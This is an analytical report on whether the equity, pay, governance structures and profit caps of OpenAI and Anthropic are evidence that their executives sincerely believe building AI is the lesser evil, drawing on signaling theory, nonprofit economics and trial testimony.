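# Equity, Pay and Governance at OpenAI and Anthropic as Evidence of Executives' Motives

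## The claim under test and the legal terms needed to judge it

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are two of the leading American AI developers. Their chief executives warn that AI could do enormous harm, and that people could even lose control of it, yet both companies keep building it. The executives argue that this is justified because someone will build powerful AI whether or not they do, and it is better for careful people to get there before careless or hostile ones. This report calls this argument the lesser-evil claim.

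Both companies also have unusual legal structures, which their leaders say protect the public interest from pressure to make profits. Those structures and the executives' shares, pledges, contracts and private letters are evidence, of uneven quality, about whether the executives mean what they say.

### The claim in the leaders' words

Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, made the argument before the company existed. On 25 May 2015 he wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In the same email, he suggested a nonprofit through which the technology would belong to the world, while the people working on it would get startup-like compensation if it succeeded. The email became public through a lawsuit, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it.

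Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a recent version in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also cited the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely, and said that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to think otherwise. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, Anthropic presents the same reasoning as a conditional bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave it to others.

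The argument works only if powerful AI is coming whatever any one company does. The company making the argument must also be more careful than whoever would take its place, and its participation must not add more danger by speeding up AI than its care removes. Amodei is fairly open about the difficulty of that last condition. He thinks Anthropic lowers the risk from the whole industry because its good safety practices win recruits and customers, which leads competitors to copy them. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but he concedes that the method works better for a company in the lead and that being in the lead speeds up the field.

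The worse actor has changed over the years. In 2015 it was Google, and in Amodei's essays of 2026 it is authoritarian governments. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, described a choice between a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and one in which power over it is widely spread. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman signed with the company's president, Greg Brockman, on 30 November 2026, adds that competition helps to prevent a concentration of power. Naming a different rival is no sign of bad faith, since the field has changed since 2015. But it does make the claim hard to refute, because those who make it can nearly always name a new worse actor. Altman's recent version is also weakened because OpenAI is itself one of the few companies that could end up holding that power.

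An obvious complaint is that the leaders' conduct does not match their alarm. In *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (September 2026), Umoh asked what it means to warn of catastrophe while competing to make the technology more powerful, and observed that the limits Amodei was then proposing depended on the whole industry rather than on Anthropic acting alone. This is mostly fair, although in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) Amodei did commit Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, whether or not other companies did the same. He left common limits on the pace of progress for companies to agree on together, with government help. Someone who sincerely believed the lesser-evil claim would propose the same, since in their view slowing down alone hands the lead to someone worse, but so would someone who simply preferred not to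 slow down.

### Why the motive matters

Suppose an engineer opens a floodgate and floods a farm, explaining that the town downstream would otherwise have flooded. If that is true, and is why the engineer did it, most people will excuse the act, though they may think the farmer deserves compensation. Now suppose a second engineer does the same thing in the same storm and gives the same explanation, but had quietly arranged to buy the farm cheaply once it failed. The town survives and the farmer loses the same crop in both cases, but most people would see the second engineer as someone who used the town's safety as a pretext for profit.

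Knowing the engineer's motive helps to predict what will happen when the river falls. This is useful even to someone who judges acts purely by their results and thinks that opening the gate was right both times, and that the motive affects only our opinion of the engineer. When the river falls, the first engineer has no reason to keep the gate open, while the second has a reason to keep it open and insist that the water is still high. The farmer may be unable to read the gauge. AI executives are in a similar position, because they know more than the public about what their systems can do and how close their rivals are, and their justification holds only while certain facts remain true. Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if it lost faith in safe AI is in effect a promise to close the gate, and its reliability depends on his motive for opening it.

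### What sincerity is

Sincerity means believing what one says and acting for the reason one gives. An executive might meet the first condition but not the second, by fully believing the lesser-evil claim but doing the job for the money. To test this, we would need to see what the executive would do if the belief went away and the rewards stayed, or the reverse. Nobody can run that experiment, so people look instead at arrangements that would have required an insincere person to give up too much.

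A financial interest shows that money could have motivated a person, but not that it did. A surgeon may charge a great deal and still operate in order to heal. Someone who owns no shares may still want fame, power or a place in history, all of which an AI company can supply. Altman's 2015 email offered talented researchers both a mission and the chance of large rewards, and a recruit could sincerely have wanted both.

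Sincerity also doesn't make anyone right. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, describes a Silicon Valley bubble whose members really think that their work is for the good of humanity. People in such a bubble would pass any test of sincerity, but they could still be badly wrong about whether AI is inevitable or whether they are the careful ones. People also find it easy to believe what it benefits them to believe. Someone who has talked himself into the lesser-evil claim because his career depends on it is not lying, and may well count as sincere by the definition above, but his belief is poor evidence that the claim is true.

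Whether an executive will be trustworthy in future is a separate question from whether they are sincere now. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that Amodei's concern about AI is genuine, but still would not leave him with so much power. Karpf worries about incentives and about an industry policing itself, and argues that emerging technologies tend to develop in whatever direction is profitable unless regulation changes what the market rewards. Even proof that an executive is sincere would not settle how much power they should have, because they could still break a promise under pressure or hand the company to a successor who never made it.

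### Who gets the money and who gets the votes

Equity is an ownership share in a company. A share usually carries two kinds of rights. Economic rights are a claim on profits and on the proceeds if someone buys the company. Control rights are the power to vote on certain large decisions and to elect the directors, who oversee the company and choose its chief executive. A company's founders can separate the two by creating different classes of share, and much of this report depends on that separation.

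Larch Filters is an invented company that makes water filters. It has 1,000 "money shares", which carry economic rights and no votes, and one "voting share", which carries all the votes and no economic rights. Tomas, who put up the capital, owns 800 money shares. Wes, an engineer, has a grant of the other 200 as part of his pay. Ingrid, the founder, holds the voting share.

Wes's shares vest over four years, meaning that he earns 50 of them for each year he stays. If a buyer pays $10 million for Larch after the four years, Tomas receives $8 million, Wes $2 million and Ingrid nothing. If Wes leaves after two years instead, he keeps the 100 shares that have vested and the other 100 lapse. That leaves 900 money shares, so a sale at $9 million would bring Tomas $8 million and Wes $1 million. Vested equity is pay for work already done, so taking it back would be close to reclaiming past wages.

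Ingrid has no economic stake in Larch, but she can still gain from it. She picks the directors, so she can keep herself in charge and draw a salary, and she can block a sale that would make Tomas rich. Directors she chose could also vote next year to issue her some money shares. Her lack of a stake is therefore good evidence about her motives only to the extent that it would be hard to reverse. Tomas, by contrast, stands to collect most of the money but cannot remove any of the directors.

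Suppose Ingrid now gives her voting share to a nonprofit. A nonprofit may take in more than it spends and may pay its staff reasonable salaries, but it may not distribute the surplus to its founders, directors or members as a company pays dividends to shareholders. It must use the surplus for its stated purpose. A nonprofit can still own shares in a profit-making business and become very rich from them. The restriction applies only to the nonprofit's own money, so the business can still pay profits to its other investors.

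### What a public benefit corporation's directors owe

In an ordinary company, stockholders elect the directors, can remove them and can sue them for breaching their duties. Anthropic notes in its account of its governance that only stockholders have these rights, all of which push directors towards stockholders' financial interests. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told ABC News that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Elon Musk's offer, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public square, because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth.

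A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance three things. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, lists them as the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. If Twitter had been a PBC, its board could have weighed more than the price. A PBC's directors largely decide how much weight to give each of the three, and a public benefit is much harder to measure than a profit.

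The weak point of the PBC form is enforcement. Suppose Larch becomes a PBC and saves money by discharging waste into a river. The directors should weigh the interests of the people downstream. If they do not, those people may have a case under pollution law, but they cannot sue the directors for failing to balance interests properly. Only stockholders can do that, and Tomas, the stockholder with the most at stake, profits from the discharge. Anthropic concedes that the PBC form lets directors consider the public without making them answerable to it, and gave this as a reason for adding another body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

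PBC status mostly protects directors who already want to give up some profit, and does little to compel those who don't. It also shifts power from shareholders to the board, so an executive with no altruistic motive could welcome it simply as a way to limit interference from investors. Listed PBCs such as the glasses retailer Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade are far smaller than either AI company, so there is little precedent for how the duty holds up with this much money involved. Kreps expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

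### The two companies in December 2026

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, announced in December 2015. Altman is its chief executive and Brockman its president. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit set up a for-profit arm in 2019, at first with a cap on investors' returns. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), written by the board's chair, announced that this arm had become a PBC, OpenAI Group, in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. The Foundation owns about 26% of the business and can appoint and remove all of its directors, according to *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Its control is thus much greater than its ownership share, but it still has a large financial interest,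 because the better the company does, the more the Foundation can spend on its charitable work.

Seven OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted a company that put safety more clearly first, as ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) recounts. They include Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president and chairs its board. Anthropic is a Delaware PBC whose stated benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and its market value was $1.75 trillion at the end of that day. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect four of its seven directors. The founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters,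 including the choice of the other three directors. The special shares that give the trustees and the founders these powers carry no right to profits, like Ingrid's share in Larch.

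## When a financial or legal arrangement is evidence of a motive

A financial or legal arrangement is evidence that a leader is sincere only to the extent that sincere leaders are more likely to adopt it than insincere ones. For example, if a greedy or power-hungry leader would be just as likely to turn down shares in his own company, or to let outside trustees choose the board, then doing so is not evidence either way, however generous it looks.

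A company's statement of its ethical commitments has the same weakness. Rosenstock (2023) argued in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that such a statement cannot by itself signal ethical intent, because to do so it would have to reliably accompany ethical behaviour. Rosenstock also warned against treating every misleading signal as a trick, since people often send signals unintentionally. So asking whether an insincere leader would have signed the same documents is not an accusation.

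### How far one arrangement should change our minds

Imagine 200 leaders of AI companies, 100 of them sincere and 100 not. A leader picked at random has a 50% chance of being sincere. Suppose 30 of the sincere leaders and 20 of the insincere ones would decline equity. Of the 50 who decline, 30 are sincere, so learning that a leader has declined equity should raise our estimate of the chance that they are sincere from 50% to 60%.

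Suppose also that 20 of the sincere leaders, but only 2 of the insincere ones, would accept a large, irreversible loss. Then 20 of the 22 who accept it, or 91%, are sincere. Fewer sincere leaders accept the loss than decline equity, but accepting it is much better evidence of sincerity because so few insincere leaders do.

The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, a general rule that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) explains for evidence in court. Here that ratio is the share of sincere leaders who would do the thing divided by the share of insincere leaders who would. It is 1.5 for declining equity and 10 for the irreversible loss. A sceptic who starts out thinking that only 20% of AI leaders are sincere should move to 27% after seeing only the first, or to 71% after seeing only the second. Two people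 who agree on these ratios can still disagree about whether a leader is sincere, because they may have started with different odds.

On these figures, a leader's refusal to accept the irreversible loss is very weak evidence of greed. Eighty of the sincere leaders and 98 of the insincere ones would refuse it, so a refusal lowers our belief that a leader is sincere only from 50% to 45%.

Nobody knows what percentage of good people would make a given sacrifice, or what percentage of other people would, and there are too few AI executives to estimate either. How strongly the sacrifice indicates a good motive depends equally on both percentages, but people who admire it tend to think only about why a good person would make it.

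### Several signals with a common cause

Leaders often adopt several reassuring arrangements together. If a company has three, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, multiplying the ratios gives about 3.4 and raises our belief that its leaders are sincere from 50% to 77%. This is correct only if the arrangements are independent among sincere leaders and among insincere ones, meaning that leaders in either group who adopt one are no more likely than the rest of that group to adopt the others.

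Suppose instead that a consultant sells all three as a package for attracting idealistic staff, and that every leader takes all three or none. Then 30 sincere leaders and 20 insincere ones have all three, so our belief should stay at 60% when we learn that a leader with one arrangement also has the other two.

Courts have convicted people after treating related facts as independent. In 1964, prosecutors in Los Angeles accused Janet and Malcolm Collins of robbery because they matched an unusual description. A mathematician multiplied the supposed frequencies of features such as a beard, a moustache and a yellow convertible, and got odds of 1 in 12 million. But men with beards often have moustaches too, and California's Supreme Court reversed the conviction. In Britain, a paediatrician at Sally Clark's murder trial squared a 1 in 8,543 chance of cot death to get 1 in 73 million for two deaths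 in one family, although siblings share genes and a home. An appeal court later overturned her conviction.

A company's legal structure, pay and public promises usually come from the same few people at about the same time, so they should count as closer to one piece of evidence than to several. A sacrifice that the same people make years later, when their lawyers and investors are pressing them not to, adds much more evidence.

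### When a costly act can separate people

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence 1973) shows when a costly act can reveal a hidden quality. In its example, an employer cannot tell how productive applicants are before hiring them. Some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2. Both groups can buy education, which in the example does not affect their productivity. Counting time and effort as well as money, *y* units of education cost a less productive worker *y* and a more productive worker *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units of education and 1 to everyone else.

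Education short of the threshold or beyond it doesn't raise a worker's wage, so each worker gets either none or exactly *y\**. An unproductive worker ends up with 1 without education and 2 − *y\** with it, and so is better off without it if *y\** is above 1. A productive worker ends up with 1 without it and 2 − *y\**/2 with it, and so is better off with it if *y\** is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly. At 1.5, for example, a productive worker ends up with 1.25 by qualifying, while an unproductive one would end up with only 0.5 and so takes the wage of 1 instead.

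For a company's leader, the reward is trust rather than a higher wage. A sacrifice separates the sincere from the insincere if the benefit of being trusted is greater than the sacrifice's cost to a sincere leader and less than its cost to an insincere one:

cost to the sincere < benefit of being trusted < cost to the insincere

A sacrifice reveals nothing about motives if it is so small that everyone makes it. Spence showed that a qualification can persist even when it conveys nothing, because anyone without it looks bad. The same could happen to public benefit status if investors and recruits come to expect it of every AI company. A sacrifice can also be so large that nobody makes it. Rosenstock worried that, for AI developers, a sacrifice large enough to be informative may be incompatible with staying competitive, in which case sincere leaders may have no workable way to prove their sincerity.

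How much a sacrifice hurts must also depend on the quality we want to detect. Spence noted that the same characteristic can signal one kind of ability and not another. Giving up money hurts a greedy person more than a generous one, so it can distinguish them. But it may hurt someone who wants power or fame no more than it hurts an idealist, so Altman's lack of equity in OpenAI is better evidence against greed than against ambition.

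Trust may also be worth more to the insincere, who can abuse it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince its rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It argues that spending money up front would not work, because an aggressive government has even more to gain from being trusted than a restrained one, so it would spend the same amount and wait. A founder with bad intentions could do the same, since trust in a company that may become worth a trillion dollars is worth a very large payment. The comparison is limited because Patell and Guest were worried about a state so powerful that nobody could punish it, whereas AI companies still have to answer to courts and legislatures.

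### Revealing a motive or making it matter less

A signal reveals a person's motive, while a commitment makes the motive matter less by changing what the person can do later or what they would gain by doing it.

Ingrid, the founder of Larch Filters, might spend $1 million of her savings on cleaning up the river beside her factory. This would be a signal of her motives, because she cannot get the money back, but it would not stop her from discharging waste next year. Alternatively, Larch's bank might lend only on the condition that an independent inspector can close the factory. This would be a commitment, because it would protect the river whatever her motives were, but it would reveal little about them, since she needed the loan. If she had given the inspector that power without being asked, the arrangement would have been both a signal and a commitment.

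CSET, a technology policy research centre at Georgetown University, has applied four types of costly signal to AI, including to private companies' releases of language models. Sunk costs come immediately, whatever happens later, as when someone leaves a well-paid job. Installment costs come later but are just as unavoidable. Tying hands means making a public promise that would be embarrassing or expensive to break. Reducible costs come up front, but the person can recover them by behaving in a certain way, as a founder might if a third party held her shares and returned them only if she kept her word. Patell and Guest point out that sunk and installment costs do not change what a person prefers to do afterwards. Tied hands and reducible costs can change that preference if the penalty for cheating is larger than the gain.

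Signals also go out of date. Patell and Guest note that a government's aims can shift because new people take over or because the same people change, perhaps as overwhelming power comes within reach. Both can happen in a company. A founder's sacrifice in 2015 is at most evidence of that founder's motives in 2015. A commitment can outlast a change in someone's motives if that person cannot cancel it.

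### Why people trust nonprofits, and why a selfish founder might start one

In 1980, the legal scholar Henry Hansmann gave the best-known explanation of why people trust nonprofits. Buyers often cannot judge the quality of what they are paying for, so a contract does not protect them well, a problem Hansmann called contract failure. A nonprofit's managers are not allowed to distribute its profits to themselves, so they have less to gain by lowering quality. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) gives the example of people who prefer a nonprofit college because they expect it to put education ahead of profit. The case for a nonprofit AI developer is similar, because outsiders can hardly tell how carefully a company has tested its models.

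A founder does not have to be good to see the attraction. *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) models a founder who chooses a legal form, collects payment from customers and only then decides how good the product will be. Customers cannot prove in court that the quality was poor. Each improvement in quality costs the founder more money than the last, but the founder also suffers a non-monetary loss, *b*, for each unit of quality withheld.

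In an ordinary company, the founder keeps every dollar saved, so they improve the product only until the next unit of quality costs *b*. A nonprofit's founder can take the surplus only as perks, such as a nicer office or longer holidays, and values each dollar of perks at only *d* dollars, where *d* is less than 1. Saving money is therefore less tempting, and the founder improves the product until the next unit of quality costs *b/d*. If perks are worth half as much as cash, that limit is twice the ordinary founder's. Customers expect the higher quality and pay the nonprofit more.

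According to research that Glaeser and Shleifer cite, for-profit nursing homes used more sedatives to keep patients calm. Suppose that families' distrust would limit a for-profit home's profit to $1.5 million, while a nonprofit would earn $4 million, which its founder could take only as perks. A founder who values perks at half their price would get $2 million of value from the nonprofit and choose it out of pure self-interest. Now suppose demand grows and adds $10 million to the profit under either form. The nonprofit would offer $14 million in perks, worth $7 million to the founder, while the for-profit home would offer $11.5 million in cash, so the same selfish founder would prefer the for-profit form. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that very profitable firms are unlikely to be nonprofits.

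In this model, *b* can stand for either the founder's concern for customers or damage to the founder's reputation. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so the choice of a nonprofit does not show which one motivated the founder. Glaeser and Shleifer still think that more altruistic founders will generally find the nonprofit form more attractive, and that choosing it could signal altruism where people cannot otherwise recognise it. They also stress that the form works as a commitment only if the founder cannot later convert the nonprofit into a company and pocket the profits. In 2001 they thought American law prevented this fairly well.

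*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that nonprofit managers also cheat, since poor quality saves them effort as well as money. It adds that nonprofit status cannot be an effective signal because it costs untrustworthy and inefficient providers even less than trustworthy ones, which would violate Spence's condition. This argument is fairly strong for start-ups that have no profits yet, since they give up none by becoming nonprofits. It is weaker for a nonprofit that remains one after it becomes profitable.

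A nursing home also differs from an AI company in who can put financial pressure on it. Families who distrust a home can pay less or go elsewhere, which rewards the founder for being trustworthy. People who never use an AI system but might be harmed by an accident with it can't put that pressure on the company.

### Other reasons to adopt the same arrangement

Recruiting is a strong rival explanation for much of what AI companies do. A researcher may accept lower pay, or work harder, for a cause, but not to make the founder rich. *Thanks for nothing* (2010), an article on nonprofits and their workers, describes theories in which nonprofit status assures people that nobody will appropriate the money or labour they donate. A founder who gives up a financial stake may attract talented staff who would otherwise have joined a richer competitor.

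The need to raise money can lead to similar arrangements while the money comes from donors, who want the same assurance. It explains them less well once a company depends on commercial investors, who would normally prefer no limit on their returns. A company may also hope to keep regulators away by appearing to restrain itself. If so, its promises should become more generous when a new law looks likely.

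Declining shares is a smaller sacrifice than it looks when the person is already rich. Shares worth $1 billion would transform the life of someone who rents a flat, but they would change very little for someone who already has several billion. A person who wants power or fame may also be glad to give up money to get it.

None of these explanations rules out sincerity, but they weaken the evidence for it because they mean more insincere leaders would have done the same thing. In the earlier example, 20 sincere leaders and 2 insincere ones would accept an irreversible loss. If the loss also helped with recruiting, another 10 in each group might accept it for that reason. That would make 30 sincere leaders and 12 insincere ones, so the probability that a leader who accepted the loss was sincere would fall from 91% to 71%.

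### Promises that become expensive only with success

The founder of a small company promises to give away 80% of her shares if they are ever worth $10 billion. If she thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of that, the promise costs her $8 million on average, although she may have almost nothing in the bank. It will probably feel like less, because she would still have $2 billion, and another $8 billion would hardly change how she lives. She gains the trust of staff and donors immediately. If she can also rewrite the promise later, she could make it insincerely at almost no cost, planning to drop it if the shares ever become worth that much.

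Once her shares are worth $10 billion, keeping the promise costs her $8 billion, so keeping it then is far better evidence of her motives than making it was. OpenAI's profit cap, which limited investors' returns only above a very high level, was an early promise of this type.

The cost also depends on what the founder expected. People who accept the lesser-evil claim usually believe that AI will transform the economy. If the founder gave herself a 10% chance of success, the expected cost of her promise was $800 million, which may have been a bigger sacrifice than outsiders thought. But Patell and Guest observe that sums that are enormous today could seem trivial if AI brings massive economic growth. A founder who expects that much growth might not miss the money.

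Early on, founders will promise to accept strict limits before they know how much they will have to give up. If nobody can undo such a promise later, it may protect the public very well while revealing little about the person who made it.

### Does profiting from an act undermine its justification?

Philosophers disagree about what follows if an executive both believes the lesser-evil claim and wants to be rich. On one view, wanting to be rich reduces only the credit the executive deserves. John Stuart Mill wrote in *Utilitarianism* that someone who saves a drowning person does right whether they act from duty or in the hope of payment. Immanuel Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices because honesty is good for business, does what duty requires but earns no moral credit for it. Both philosophers separated what a person ought to do from how much we should admire them for doing it. On this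 view, AI executives could make billions and still be justified in building AI, if the lesser-evil claim is true.

The opposing view is that a bad motive can make the act itself wrong. Thomas Aquinas held that a war with a just cause and lawful authority can still be unlawful if those who wage it have wicked intentions. The view has some appeal for lesser-evil arguments, because these arguments are used to excuse something normally wrong, such as exposing people to a danger they never agreed to, and the excuse exists for a purpose. A police officer may have good legal grounds to search a house, but if he goes in only to read his former wife's letters, many people would say he has abused his power, not merely that he deserves no praise.

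But this view can forbid an act that everyone needs. If the engineer who stands to profit from the flooded farm is the only person who can reach the floodgate, hardly anyone would want him to leave it shut and let the town drown. So the credit view seems right about a single, necessary act.

But the leaders of an AI company keep making decisions after the original one to build, such as how long to test a model, and a wish for profit can distort these even if the original decision was justified. Experiments on self-serving judgement suggest that the leaders may not notice. Mill made a related point about a tyrant who rescues a drowning enemy in order to torture him. He thought the tyrant differs from an ordinary rescuer in more than motive, because the rescue is only the first step of a different act. Likewise, an executive who developed AI carefully in order to rule with it would be carrying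 out a different plan, and the lesser-evil claim does not justify the rest of that plan.

A position between the two views is that the act is right but the profit belongs to somebody else. The engineer was right to open the gate, but he should return the farm, or at least pay what it was worth before the flood. Someone who thinks this about AI will care whether executives give their wealth away, even if the gift proves nothing about their motives, because they will see the wealth as owed to the people who bore the risk.

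### Three questions to ask of any arrangement

*What did the decision-maker give up?* This depends on what they expected and cared about at the time. A limit on investors' profits costs the investors money, but a chief executive who owns no shares may lose very little by it. What the decision-maker gained also counts, since even a self-interested person has reason to make a sacrifice if the trust it earns is worth more to them than what they give up.

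If a founder can reverse an arrangement, alone or through directors the founder chose, an insincere founder can agree to it and take the benefit back later. An arrangement that can be reversed only with the consent of people who would lose by it is better evidence of the founder's motives, and it also binds the founder more firmly. A reversible arrangement can still become good evidence later if the people who could have cancelled it had strong reasons to and did not.

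The details of an arrangement often help show what else would explain it. A sacrifice helps with recruiting, fundraising or placating regulators only if people know about it, so these motives explain a sacrifice that the company advertises much better than one it kept quiet. They also explain a broad promise better than a specific clause that makes the promise hard to escape.

Suppose Ingrid gives her voting share to a nonprofit, announces it in a press release and keeps the right to appoint the nonprofit's board. She gives up little control, because the board will probably vote as she wants and she can undo most of the gift's effect by appointing new members. The favourable publicity would be reason enough for an insincere founder to do the same. An insincere founder would be much less likely to later give up the right to appoint the board, without publicity and just before a sale that the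 board might block.

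## OpenAI's profit cap and the 2023 attempt to remove its chief executive

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. Its backers pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI says it received only about $130 million (The Economist, *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say over Sam Altman*). In March 2019, OpenAI announced that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff and had created a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, to raise the money (OpenAI, 2019).

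As a nonprofit, OpenAI had no shares to sell to investors or grant to employees, but OpenAI LP could offer both groups a stake. OpenAI chose to limit how much each investor and employee could ever receive, rather than make the new arm an ordinary business, and assigned everything above the limit to the nonprofit. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, heard about this "capped-profit" design while OpenAI was raising $500 million. He testified at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had never seen anything like it, GeekWire reported.

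### How the cap worked

OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor in advance. Those in the first round, including Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of the entrepreneur Reid Hoffman, could receive up to 100 times their investment. TechCrunch pointed out at the time that a $10 million investor would reach the cap only after receiving $1 billion. If that stake would otherwise have paid $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would take the other $500 million. The cap would not affect a payout of $900 million.

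OpenAI expected to offer later investors lower multiples because they would be taking less risk, and it did so. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, but Fortune (2019) reported that it was not part of the 100-fold round. It added $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). In planning documents from early 2023, Microsoft set a target return of $92 billion on the whole $13 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). That is about seven times the investment, which fits Altman's 2021 remark, recorded in the online post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, that the cap was in "single digits now".

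The contracts also set the order of payment. Under the terms that Fortune (2023) described, the "first close partners", possibly the earliest investors, would recover their investment. Microsoft would then take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its own. If OpenAI made $4 billion a year in profit, Microsoft would receive $3 billion and would need more than four years to recover $13 billion. At the time, OpenAI expected to lose more than $508 million for 2022.

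The nonprofit had to wait for most of its money. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, explained that under the 2023 terms OpenAI had to make about $275 billion to meet every investor's target. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that the nonprofit's own target within that sum was $6.08 billion, 100 times the $60.8 million at which the agreement valued the intellectual property it had contributed. The nonprofit would therefore get about 2.2% of the first $275 billion, and then everything above that.

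If OpenAI had paid out exactly $275 billion, the nonprofit would have received $6 billion and Microsoft $92 billion. If it had paid out $1 trillion on the same terms, the nonprofit would have received about $731 billion. Schizer asked whether Microsoft's contribution could have been worth 15 times the nonprofit's. OpenAI called three experts to rebut his testimony, according to Local News Matters. His comparison is fair for a moderately successful OpenAI, but it leaves out the very large profits that the cap was designed for.

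### The 20% annual increase

In November 2023, The Economist reported that a rule change would raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI had not acknowledged the change when *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* appeared. A memo that Musk's lawyer produced at the 2026 trial confirmed it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had written the memo to the company's board in January 2023. GeekWire reported that a footnote provided for a 20% annual increase in Microsoft's return from 2025. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, confirmed the memo's figures. According to Luciano-Adams, Microsoft's target would also rise with inflation. The memo covers only Microsoft, but Schizer testified that the increases applied to investors generally.

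After *n* annual increases of 20%, the cap is 1.2ⁿ times its original size. It doubles in about four years and is 38 times as large after 20. The investor who put $10 million into the first round could then receive up to $38 billion, more than 3,800 times the original stake, instead of $1 billion. Microsoft's target would be $3.5 trillion if OpenAI had paid nothing towards it in the meantime.

A stake could also grow quickly for decades without reaching a cap that rises by 20% a year. If it was worth half its cap in 2025 and grew at the same rate as the cap, it would still be worth half its cap in 2045. The nonprofit would receive less as a result. If every investor's target rose for ten years and nothing was paid out, the investors would be due about $1.7 trillion before the nonprofit received any remainder. A payout of $1 trillion would then leave no remainder, whereas the unadjusted terms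 would have given the nonprofit 73% of it.

There is an innocent reason for such a clause, since investors who wait 20 years for their money want a larger return than those who wait five, and a fixed cap doesn't compensate them for the delay. But 20% is a high rate, and it changed what OpenAI had promised. Under the original cap, the nonprofit would have received money if OpenAI ever became extraordinarily profitable, whereas with the increase it would receive money only if that happened soon.

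### Was the cap a sacrifice?

The case for calling the profit cap a sacrifice begins with a 2019 statement by OpenAI's leaders that, if they succeeded, they would create "orders of magnitude more value" than they would owe to investors and staff. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* likewise says the caps were meant to send the vast majority of the profits from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to the nonprofit. Ordinary companies make no such promise. Investors and staff who believed that AGI would earn trillions were therefore agreeing to give up most of that money.

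In a July 2019 email to colleagues, which GeekWire found among the court filings, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, noted that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and wrote that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She expected Microsoft to make its real money by selling computing power to OpenAI, which the cap didn't limit. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk made a similar complaint at the trial, saying that with a "super high" cap OpenAI was "really a for-profit". Musk owns a competing AI company and was suing OpenAI, so Hood's private email is the better evidence.

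Microsoft's investment illustrates how high a 100-fold cap is. In October 2025 OpenAI valued Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% at about $135 billion, around ten times the $13 billion or so that Microsoft had invested. A 100-fold return would have been about $1.3 trillion, more than twice the value of the whole company on those figures.

Yet Microsoft's actual limit was $92 billion, well below $135 billion. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because $135 billion is the value of shares that OpenAI had just freed from any cap by converting its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. Still, the caps in the later rounds were low enough that a spectacular success could reach them.

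Even the 100-fold cap may have come close to limiting the first investors' returns. A reader's comment on *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* argues that if OpenAI was worth $3 billion or less in 2019, a valuation of $300 billion would already have taken them to their cap. This overlooks later sales of new stakes, which reduce earlier investors' percentages. If those sales had halved the first investors' percentage, a $3 billion starting valuation would have given them a 50-fold return. They still had a realistic prospect of reaching the cap, unlike late investors. Advisor Perspectives (2025) observed that SoftBank, which was investing $30 billion, was unlikely to get 100 times its money back, whereas early backers such as Khosla Ventures and Peter Thiel stood to gain more from the cap's removal.

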